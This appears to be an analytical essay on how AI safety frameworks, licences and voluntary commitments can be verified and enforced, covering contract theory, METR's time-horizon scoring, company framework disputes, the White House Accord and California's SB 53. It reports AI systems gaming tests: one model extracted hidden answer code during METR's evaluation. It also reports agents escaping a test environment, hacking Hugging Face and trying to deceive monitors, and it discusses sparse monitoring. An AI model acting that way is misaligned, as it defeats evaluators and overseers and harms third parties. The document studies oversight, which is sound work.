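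A recording would have made the fact verifiable, if someone other than the developer had kept a copy. Many conditions on AI are harder to verify because the important facts are not even observable to both sides, since the developer's staff work with the model every day and the authority's staff don't.

Oliver Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, adds that real contracts are ambiguous and omit important things, so a lot depends on who has the right to decide what was left out. In his example, a power plant builds next to a coal mine and needs pure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to specify in advance. Ten years later, the impurity that matters is ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and since the contract doesn't rule it out, the mine may be within its rights to supply it. Hart's general answer is that the owner of an asset decides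 how to use it in cases the contract doesn't cover.

If a licence limits a hosted AI model's help only with biological weapons and hacking, and the model turns out to be unusually good at defrauding pensioners, the developer, as the model's owner, can keep selling access until someone changes the licence.

Economists have looked for ways to prove to a court a fact that only the parties can observe. Hart describes one that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole worked out in 1999. Suppose the mine's manager claims that a tonne of coal costs her $80 to supply, and the power plant, which pays more when her costs are higher, believes it costs her $60. The plant challenges her, and she pays a large fine to a third party. She is then offered the chance to supply the coal at $70. If her cost is $60, she will accept and make $10 a tonne, which proves that she lied, and the plant receives the fine. If her cost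 is $80, she will refuse, and the plant must pay a fine too. Since both sides can predict this, the manager tells the truth from the start.

The scheme is ingenious, but Hart knows of no contract that uses it, and he suspects this is because people are not fully rational. It would also be hard to use for AI, because it works only if both sides know the true figure, and the developer of a new model may be as unsure of it as the authority.

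### Rules and standards

A term in a contract or law is a rule if its drafters decide in advance what it requires, and a standard if they leave the judge to decide that when a dispute arises. "No release if more than 1% of these attacks get past the safeguards" is a rule, while "No release if the model gives meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon" is a standard. Many terms are somewhere in between.

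Rules take more work to write than standards, because the drafter has to think through cases that may never happen, but standards take more work to apply. Scott and Triantis (2005) defend vague terms on roughly this ground in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*. Courts rarely see the thing that the parties care about, so they rely on proxies, which are provable facts that stand in for it. The parties can choose the proxies themselves by writing a precise term, or leave the choice to litigation by writing "best efforts". If they leave it and the contract never ends up in court, they have saved the work of choosing. If it does, the judge knows what happened, which the drafters could not have known.

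This is a good defence of vague terms between two companies that can settle a dispute with money afterwards, but it's weaker for AI releases. If a licence requires "adequate safeguards", the developer will offer the refusal rate as its proxy, the authority will offer the number of attackers who got through, and a tribunal may take months to choose between them. By then the developer may have published the weights. Commercial parties also bargain over how vague to be, whereas a developer writes its own safety framework and usually benefits from its vagueness.

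### Twelve safety frameworks

Developers have used that freedom. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Overall scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

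The totals are not a direct measure of vagueness, because many of the criteria concern other things, such as whether the company has a senior risk officer. The benchmark is also deliberately ambitious, and Anthropic has replaced the policy of May 2025 on which its score rests. (SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third.)

Eight of the twelve developers scored 10% or less on the criterion for putting numbers on their danger thresholds. They tend to use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (extra help to an attacker) without specifying how much is meaningful. None set a measurable target for its safeguards, such as a maximum share of successful jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help). Meta's framework refers to reducing risk to "moderate" levels. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for models that speed up AI research,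 gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but the next version of its framework refers only to "historical rates".

Including a number in a condition doesn't make it verifiable. xAI's framework defines the harm to be avoided as more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. This is precise, but nobody can check it before a release because it depends on a forecast. One of OpenAI's thresholds is met when a model produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. An outsider would need OpenAI's internal records to apply this threshold, and could still argue about which progress was "equivalent".

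Stelling and colleagues conclude that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment. They accept that flexible wording may suit a framework that exists mainly to help a company learn, since nobody yet knows which precautions work best. But legislators now use the same documents to hold companies to account. California can fine a developer up to $1 million if the developer violates its own framework, and Stelling and colleagues say it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

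### Eight promises and thirty indicators

An outsider can try to judge vague promises by making them precise afterwards. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and research risks to society. Fifteen companies signed that year and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the sixteen companies did what they promised.

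The commitments did not include criteria for judging whether a company had kept them, so the researchers split them into 30 indicators, using the commitments' exact wording. They marked each indicator yes or no, depending on whether the company's own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had done that part. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 (83%) and Apple satisfied 4 (13%). The average score was 53%. Eleven companies scored zero for the security of model weights.

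A "no" means only that the researchers found too little public evidence. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons not to describe in detail how they protect their model weights. Some of the "yes" answers are equally weak evidence of compliance. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images because they don't make models that produce either. OpenAI's score of 83% therefore doesn't mean that it kept 83% of its promises.

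Wang and colleagues report that two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. They call this substantial agreement, but two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time. The two scorers were colleagues who had read the same documents and had no stake in the result, yet they disagreed on nearly one case in four. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to ambiguous wording. A developer and a licensing authority with opposite interests would presumably disagree more often.

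The researchers settled their disagreements by discussion and wrote more specific criteria as they went. For example, the companies had committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", and the researchers counted this as done if a company identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed. The criterion is reasonable, but a company could object that it had never agreed to it. On "protecting children", Meta passed because it worked with two child-protection organisations, but a stricter judge could have failed it because encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

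The July 2023 version of the promises covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier. A company that never overtook its rivals could therefore argue that it had promised nothing about any model it released. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and what evidence would be sufficient to show that a company has met it.

### A limit of 40 hours

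Even a condition with a number, a test and a respected tester can leave it unclear whether a developer has broken it. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported on its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the length of task that the model can complete half the time. Length is measured by how long the task would take a human, not how long the model runs, so a model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours.

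Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave an estimated time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them raised the estimate to 71 hours, and counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours.

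A made-up example shows how much the scoring can matter. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 60 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on three and fails four. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeded on 30% of the tasks, so its horizon is below 60 hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeded on 60%, so its horizon is above 60 hours. If the scorer discards the three cheating attempts, the model solved three of the remaining seven, or 43%. Discarding attempts also leaves less data. With Sol, it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

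Suppose Sol's developer held a licence forbidding the general release of any model with a 50% time horizon above 40 hours, and released Sol to everyone. The ruling depends on how the scorer treats cheating. It can also depend on who bears the burden of proof, because METR's estimates have wide 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | If the estimate decides | If the authority must show that the whole interval is above 40 hours | If the developer must show that none of it is |
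|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No breach | No breach | No breach, just |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Breach | Depends on the interval | Breach |

The developer and the authority could agree on what the model did and still disagree about how to score it. The developer would argue that Sol gets no credit for the tasks it cheated on because it did not complete them, and that this is METR's standard method. The authority would argue that a model that can find a hidden answer key is at least as worrying as one that does the work. Both arguments are reasonable, and the wording "time horizon above 40 hours" is compatible with both. If the licence doesn't set the scoring rule, whoever does set it decides the case, and that could be METR, the authority or a judge with no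 prior knowledge of time horizons.

Counting cheating as failure also means that a developer could breach the limit by training its model to stop cheating, because a model that cheats on the long tasks scores lower than one that solves them honestly. Even under a fixed scoring rule, the score could depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, which METR believes also affect how often a model cheats.

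METR considered none of its three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares them to a scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 when you put on boots. You would question the scale rather than argue about which reading was right. A tribunal applying the 40-hour limit would have to decide which figure was right unless the licence covered a failed measurement.

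But METR did conclude, from other test results that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI, that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art. It did not think that Sol could fully automate AI research. METR weighed all the evidence and came to a view, as a judge does when applying a standard. A bare 40-hour rule would have left no room for that view, even though it was probably the most useful thing METR had to offer.

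### What a drafter can specify, and what it costs

A better clause would answer these questions before anyone runs the test:

> The developer may not offer a model to the general public if the model's 50% time horizon is above 40 hours. METR will measure the version that the developer intends to release, using version 1.1 of its task suite as of 1 June 2026, and will count cheating as success. The 40-hour limit applies to METR's central estimate. If METR reports that it cannot make a reliable estimate, the developer may not release the model.

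Applied to Sol, this gives an answer. METR had no reliable estimate, so the developer may not release it. But every part of the clause has a cost:

- Naming the test makes the condition obsolete sooner. Models improve until they exceed what the test can measure, or the test stops tracking the danger, as SB 1047's threshold for training computation would have missed o1-mini. It also tells the developer what to aim at.
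- Naming the scorer gives a private body a great deal of power, and the scorer may close, raise its prices or come to depend on the developer. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on Sol, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.
- Fixing the version and date stops the scorer from moving the limit by changing the test, but it also stops the scorer from repairing faults. The clause has to fix the version of the model too. METR had access to both the final Sol and a "railfree" version, and a developer that updates its model every few weeks would need to know which updates require a new test.
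- A rule on cheating requires someone to detect it and decide which attempts qualify, so the parties may end up arguing over individual attempts. If cheating counts as success, the clause may also block a model whose only real talent is finding bugs in tests.
- An error margin forces the drafter to choose which mistake is worse. In an earlier evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If the developer must show that the whole range is below the limit, it may have to hold back a model whose true horizon is less than half of what the licence allows. More tasks would narrow the range, but long tasks are expensive to write and to time.
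- A default for a failed test decides the hardest cases without any evidence about the model. If the default is "no release", a developer with a harmless model loses because the test broke. If it is "release", the developer benefits from every unclear result and has little reason to help the scorer get a clear one.

The default, meaning what happens if the scorer cannot reach a judgment, usually gets too little attention. Scott and Triantis point out that commercial contracts contain terms on who must prove what and to what standard, and a licence can do the same. If a release is irreversible, there is a strong case for making "no release" the default, because a wrongly delayed model can still be released later. For hosted access, a short extension while the scorer tries again may be fairer.

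The hardest problem to draft around is that a developer may aim at the test rather than the condition's purpose. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) describes the classic analysis, a 1991 paper by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Teachers paid according to test scores may put less effort into things that are harder to measure, such as creativity. Oliver Hart and two colleagues argued something similar about private prisons in the United States. Contracts with prison companies specify food, hygiene and health care in detail but leave the quality of guards largely open, so a company can save money by hiring cheap, unqualified ones.

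If a condition requires a model to refuse 95 of the 100 requests on a list, the developer can train it to refuse those requests but still help just as much when they are worded differently. Keeping the list secret helps, but then the developer can't check in advance whether it complies, and a tribunal may have to hear the evidence in private. A general standard is harder to game, because the developer doesn't know which measures the judge will use. A drafter could therefore combine a numerical limit with a general ban on doing anything mainly to improve the score. The ban would bring back some of the uncertainty that the number was supposed to remove, but only where the authority could point to signs of gaming.

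Venture capital contracts suggest another use for the number. Hart cites research by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, who found that investors in start-ups often gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level. The number determines who makes the next decision, not what happens to the company, and the founder has not necessarily done anything wrong. A licence could work the same way. If any accepted way of scoring put a model above 40 hours, the developer would lose the right to decide on the release alone, and the authority would then consider all the evidence, including the kind of overall judgement that METR made about Sol. The parties would have less reason to fight over the scoring rule, but the developer would depend on how the authority used its discretion.

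## Promises that developers interpret for themselves

The 40-hour clause would bind a developer only if someone else controlled its wording, but a developer that makes a voluntary commitment controls the wording of that commitment. Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, the developer also decides what the words mean, whether it has kept to them and whether to amend them. Contract lawyers call a promise "illusory" if the person who makes it is free not to perform it, and courts generally won't enforce such a promise. Most safety frameworks are not illusory in this sense, but it is easier for a company to reinterpret one than to openly ignore it.

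Even a precise limit doesn't help much if the developer decides which models it applies to. Gallagher, writing from the perspective of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety policies, describes such a case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act by themselves, as coding models do. Another xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

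Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked for new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that Google had done further tests and found Deep Think safe to launch. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on it all along. If she is right, Google broke its promise for a week, but only Google's staff can check which model was running.

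### The White House Accord and the Seoul commitments

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* (2026) quotes its "four layers of controls and audits":

- Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
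- An internal team. Employees check that the controls are "operating as intended" and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
- A board committee. An independent committee of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

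The phrase "as intended" gives the company wide discretion, because the company decides what its controls are meant to do. Suppose a developer sets its monitoring software to examine one in every thousand actions that its AI agents take. An auditor who finds that it examines exactly one in a thousand can truthfully report that the control operates as intended, even though almost all actions go unexamined. The Accord does call for "robust" controls, but it doesn't name anyone to decide whether examining one action in a thousand is robust.

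The Accord also doesn't name anyone to decide whether a company has broken it, for example by never hiring an auditor. National Law Review notes that the document imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The Accord doesn't set qualifications for auditors or require companies to publish audit reports, so outsiders may have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", so he can complain about a breach, but that description gives him no power to rule on one.

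A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Its job doesn't include hearing complaints under the Accord. The signatories agreed to meet regularly on standards, and they could use those meetings to question each other's conduct. But Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company's lawyers might well advise it not to challenge its rivals' conduct.

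At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies each promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. These commitments were more demanding than the Accord, which contains no such limit. But the companies set their own thresholds and judged whether a model had reached them. They had only to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved in this, "if at all".

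The Seoul commitments included one term that anyone could check, a February 2025 deadline for publishing the frameworks. According to Gallagher, xAI met the deadline with a draft that was largely placeholders and published a fuller version six months late. Nobody was responsible for declaring a breach, and xAI faced no formal consequence.

### Changing the promise

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by amending it first. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework since 2023, rested on "if-then" commitments: if a model reached a certain level of capability, Anthropic would put certain safeguards in place or pause. Version 3.0, from February 2026, no longer committed the company to pause if it could not meet the required standard. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer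 pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The other reason came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. He said that the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding them could force a commercially devastating slowdown. He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls under this pressure. But if he is right about the pressure, a strict promise that a company judges for itself can make the company's measurements less trustworthy.

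Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because the investors and computing suppliers behind large training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduce returns. Gallagher herself thinks Anthropic's policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. The company and its critics largely agree about the cause, but Anthropic concluded that it should weaken its promise, while Gallagher wants the law to impose stronger ones on all developers.

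Nobody could have ruled that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy broke version 2, because the policy had always allowed amendments. Earlier versions said that the board would approve changes after consulting a trust that Anthropic had set up. A company that follows such a procedure can drop any commitment without a breach. If changes took effect only after six months' notice, a company could not rewrite a limit to suit a model it planned to release next week, though it could still change the limits for later models.

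### Judges inside the company

Many developers assign someone inside the company to apply its framework. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The advisory group probably knows the most about the model, but it cannot stop a release that management wants.

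Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out its policy. Such an officer can help when a product team's plans conflict with the policy, but has less protection in a dispute with the chief executive. A board committee is further from management, but its members depend on whoever elects the directors. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so he can in practice replace the directors on any oversight committee the company sets up under the Accord.

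Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to address this problem. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, choose their own successors and can elect a majority of its directors. This makes them harder to remove than a committee, but a large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The trustees also don't rule on whether Anthropic has broken its policy. They can replace directors whose judgment they distrust, but that is a slow way to dispute a single release. The trust was in place when the February 2026 change went ahead.

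A board's formal power to judge may not be enough if it can't get its decisions carried out. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which controlled the company on behalf of a charity, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The dispute was not about a safety framework, but a director considering whether to block a profitable release will probably remember it.

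### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The closest thing so far to a live dispute over a breach concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. In the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but could not rule it out. The Midas Project soon alleged that OpenAI had violated California law by releasing the model without safeguards that the company's framework required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the accusation and OpenAI's denial.

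The argument is about a table in the Preparedness Framework. One column describes the risks of a model with High cyber capability, and the column beside it lists the safeguards. The list includes safeguards against misalignment (a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the risk column describes the danger of a model getting around OpenAI's monitoring as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

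OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model that had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and it promised to make this more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, and that OpenAI was confident it complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, came to the same view.

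OpenAI has a better textual argument than its critics acknowledge. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk, and misalignment safeguards most obviously address the risk involving autonomy. This reading also makes practical sense, because a model that loses track of its task after an hour can't do much by evading its monitors. But the drafters put conditions in the safeguards column where they wanted them. The misuse safeguards, for example, apply only "for external deployment", and the misalignment entry has a condition about internal deployment but none about autonomy. The critics have the stronger case on the words alone, but a neutral adjudicator could reasonably have decided for either side.

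Even if OpenAI's interpretation was correct, the company had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It admitted that it had no robust test for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model uses a computer's command line. Its framework gives a cyberattack as an example of what a model with long-range autonomy could do without human direction, and in the system card OpenAI credited GPT-5.3-Codex with "proficiency in autonomous operations" on its cyber tests. A US government testing centre found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This evidence doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, partly because OpenAI's practice networks lacked the active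 defences of a real target.

OpenAI also assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule it out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of it. Either assumption might be sensible on its own, but together they meant that the misalignment safeguards were not required. The company did not claim to have met the standard for those safeguards. It monitored internal use only after the fact, and it accepted that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on the risks of internal deployment.

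The accusers were not neutral either. Encode had helped draft the California law, and OpenAI had subpoenaed both Encode and the Midas Project in 2025 during its litigation with Elon Musk. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin called this intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or links to competitors.

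A court could have heard both sides, but no one took the case to court. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not comment on investigations, or even confirm or deny that one existed. Neither the office nor any court appears to have announced a finding on the allegation since. OpenAI's interpretation has therefore prevailed in practice, though no one outside the company has ruled that it was right.

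### How a promise becomes a legal duty

The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a legal violation, rather than just a broken promise, because SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. This exception might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, even if a court later disagreed, but it would not excuse a failure to apply the safeguards.

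Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty under SB 53, so a state court decides whether there was a violation only if the attorney general chooses to sue. That choice depends partly on staff. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

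The law doesn't specify how a court should interpret an ambiguous framework. In contract cases, judges often resolve an ambiguity against the party that wrote the document, since that party could have been clearer. This approach would have favoured the critics in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI could object that a penalty is harsher than a contract claim, and that when a law imposes a penalty, courts usually resolve ambiguity in the defendant's favour. Until a court rules, a developer's lawyers can only guess which approach it would take.

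SB 53 also lets a developer amend its framework, as long as it publishes a material change and a justification within 30 days. It seems a company could change a safeguard and then release a model on the same day. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described the law's minimum as adopting a plan of your choice and changing it as needed, "but not violating or lying about it".

Companies can also choose which of their promises to put under the law. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and left its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. She describes the framework as much less detailed than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. She argues that an outside auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow.

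Deception law covers promises that SB 53 does not. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency may decide a case itself, subject to review by an appeal court, or ask a federal judge for an injunction. Under its 1983 policy on deception, if reasonable consumers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A company could not defend itself just by explaining what it had meant. But the FTC would have to show that the statement mattered to customers, which may be hard with the Preparedness Framework because few people who pay for ChatGPT have read it.

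The FTC has also limited how companies can change their privacy policies. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, for weakening its privacy policy and applying the change to data it had already collected. A developer that weakens its safety framework for future models hasn't done quite the same thing, but the comparison is closer if customers bought a long subscription because of the old promise.

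States have similar laws, including California. On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The state argues that OpenAI misled people about how safely it developed and tested models. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI broke its own framework, so the state may be able to avoid an argument like the one about "in conjunction with".

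According to California's complaint against OpenAI, the company told Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes Bonta's allegation that the models "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors, despite the company's promises about safety. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

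Bonta's difficulty in getting the facts shows how much a developer's control of information matters, even to an official with legal powers. He formally demanded answers from OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). When he sued several weeks later, his office claimed that the company still had not answered "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and points to several briefings it gave his staff. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho suggests in Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) that discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over evidence, could produce a fuller account, though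 a settlement could end the case first. The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation, but Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June under its deceptive practices law, among other claims (PPC Land, 2026). That case concerns the safety of ChatGPT's users, so a ruling might have little bearing on release thresholds. But because of it, courts in different states may have to decide what the same company's safety statements meant, and they could disagree.

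Under securities law, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or investors can sue a company that sells shares while making a false statement that would matter to a reasonable investor, and a federal court decides the case. Whoever sues generally has to prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, which is hard if the company sincerely believed its own interpretation. Courts also dismiss many vague assurances as "puffery", sales talk that no sensible investor relies on. "We take safety seriously" would probably count as puffery, while "an outside auditor approved this model" would not. A developer that worries about such suits has a reason to keep its promises vague. Crowell & Moring notes that an advisory committee recommended last year that the SEC require companies to disclose how their boards oversee AI, which would at least give investors more specific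 statements to check.

OpenAI also made promises directly to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. It began as a charity incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so it needed both states to accept its 2025 restructuring into a more conventional company under the charity's control. As part of the settlement, the charity kept its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes the California agreement as binding.

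These undertakings are harder to escape than a promise in a blog post, because OpenAI owes them to officials who can go to court and it can't simply rewrite them. But they mostly concern who makes decisions inside OpenAI rather than what those decisions must be. If management overruled the committee, an attorney general could probably prove a breach. If the committee looked at weak safeguards and approved them, the attorney general would have to show that it hadn't really done its job, which is much harder than showing that the safeguards were weak.

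### The case for letting developers interpret

Vermeule's points about expertise and speed apply to safety frameworks too. A developer's staff can tell whether a test measured the danger or just something related to it, while an outsider may see only the published table. If a safeguard fails on a Friday night, the company can decide that its framework requires a shutdown and act before an attorney general's office opens on Monday. Requiring outside approval for every interpretation would lose both advantages.

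Strict enforcement may also discourage companies from promising anything. A company that faces penalties for breaking a detailed framework, but none for following a vague one, will write a vague one. Gallagher presents Anthropic's two frameworks as evidence of bad faith, but they are also what one would expect from a law that attaches penalties to whatever a developer chooses to write. She reports policy analyst Dean Ball's view that SB 53 may be better for not prescribing the contents of frameworks, since the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

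This is a good argument against punishing every departure from a voluntary plan, but a weaker one for giving the developer the final say. Legislators can deal with the incentive to promise less by setting minimum contents for these plans, so that a company can't reduce its legal risk by leaving them out. The developer's advantages in information and speed mostly matter for the first decision, when it has to act and nobody else is ready to. They don't explain why its interpretation should still stand six months later, after outsiders have had time to examine the evidence.

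Requiring developers to publish their interpretations earlier would help. The Midas Project argued that even if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. American taxpayers can already ask the tax authority to rule on how the law applies to a planned transaction. A developer could tell the attorney general how it reads an unclear threshold before it tests the model, and the office could object or let the reading stand. This would take up officials' time and force the developer to think about awkward cases in advance. But an interpretation that OpenAI had published before it knew how GPT-5.3-Codex scored would have been much easier to believe than one that appeared on the day of release.

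## Auditors and evaluators as finders of fact

The critics of GPT-5.3-Codex had to argue mostly from documents OpenAI had published. They couldn't read the company's test logs or ask its engineers what monitoring of internal use had caught. An outside auditor or evaluator with the right access could have done both, and several recent laws and bills provide for such a role.

### Testing, compliance and adequacy

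Outsiders can do three jobs that are easy to confuse. In the earlier example of a licence that limits a model to 1,000 users until it passes a safety test, an evaluator tests the model and reports that it refused 94 of 100 dangerous requests. A compliance reviewer checks whether the developer did what the licence or its own safety framework requires, such as testing the version it released. An adequacy reviewer considers whether those requirements are good enough, and might conclude that even 100 refusals out of 100 would mean little because every request was in English.

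A developer can fully comply with an inadequate framework, for example one that calls for monitoring only one action in a thousand. Some breaches of a sound framework are also harmless, such as filing the paperwork on a safe model a week late.

None of the three jobs produces a ruling on breach. The evaluator's 94 doesn't settle whether the model refuses "reliably". The adequacy reviewer's opinion bears on breach only if the condition itself requires adequate safeguards. The compliance reviewer comes closest, because he must decide what a rule means before he can say whether a developer followed it. A reviewer of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to choose between OpenAI's and its critics' readings of "in conjunction with". But OpenAI could have rejected his choice and continued with the release, since it had never agreed to treat a reviewer's opinion as final.

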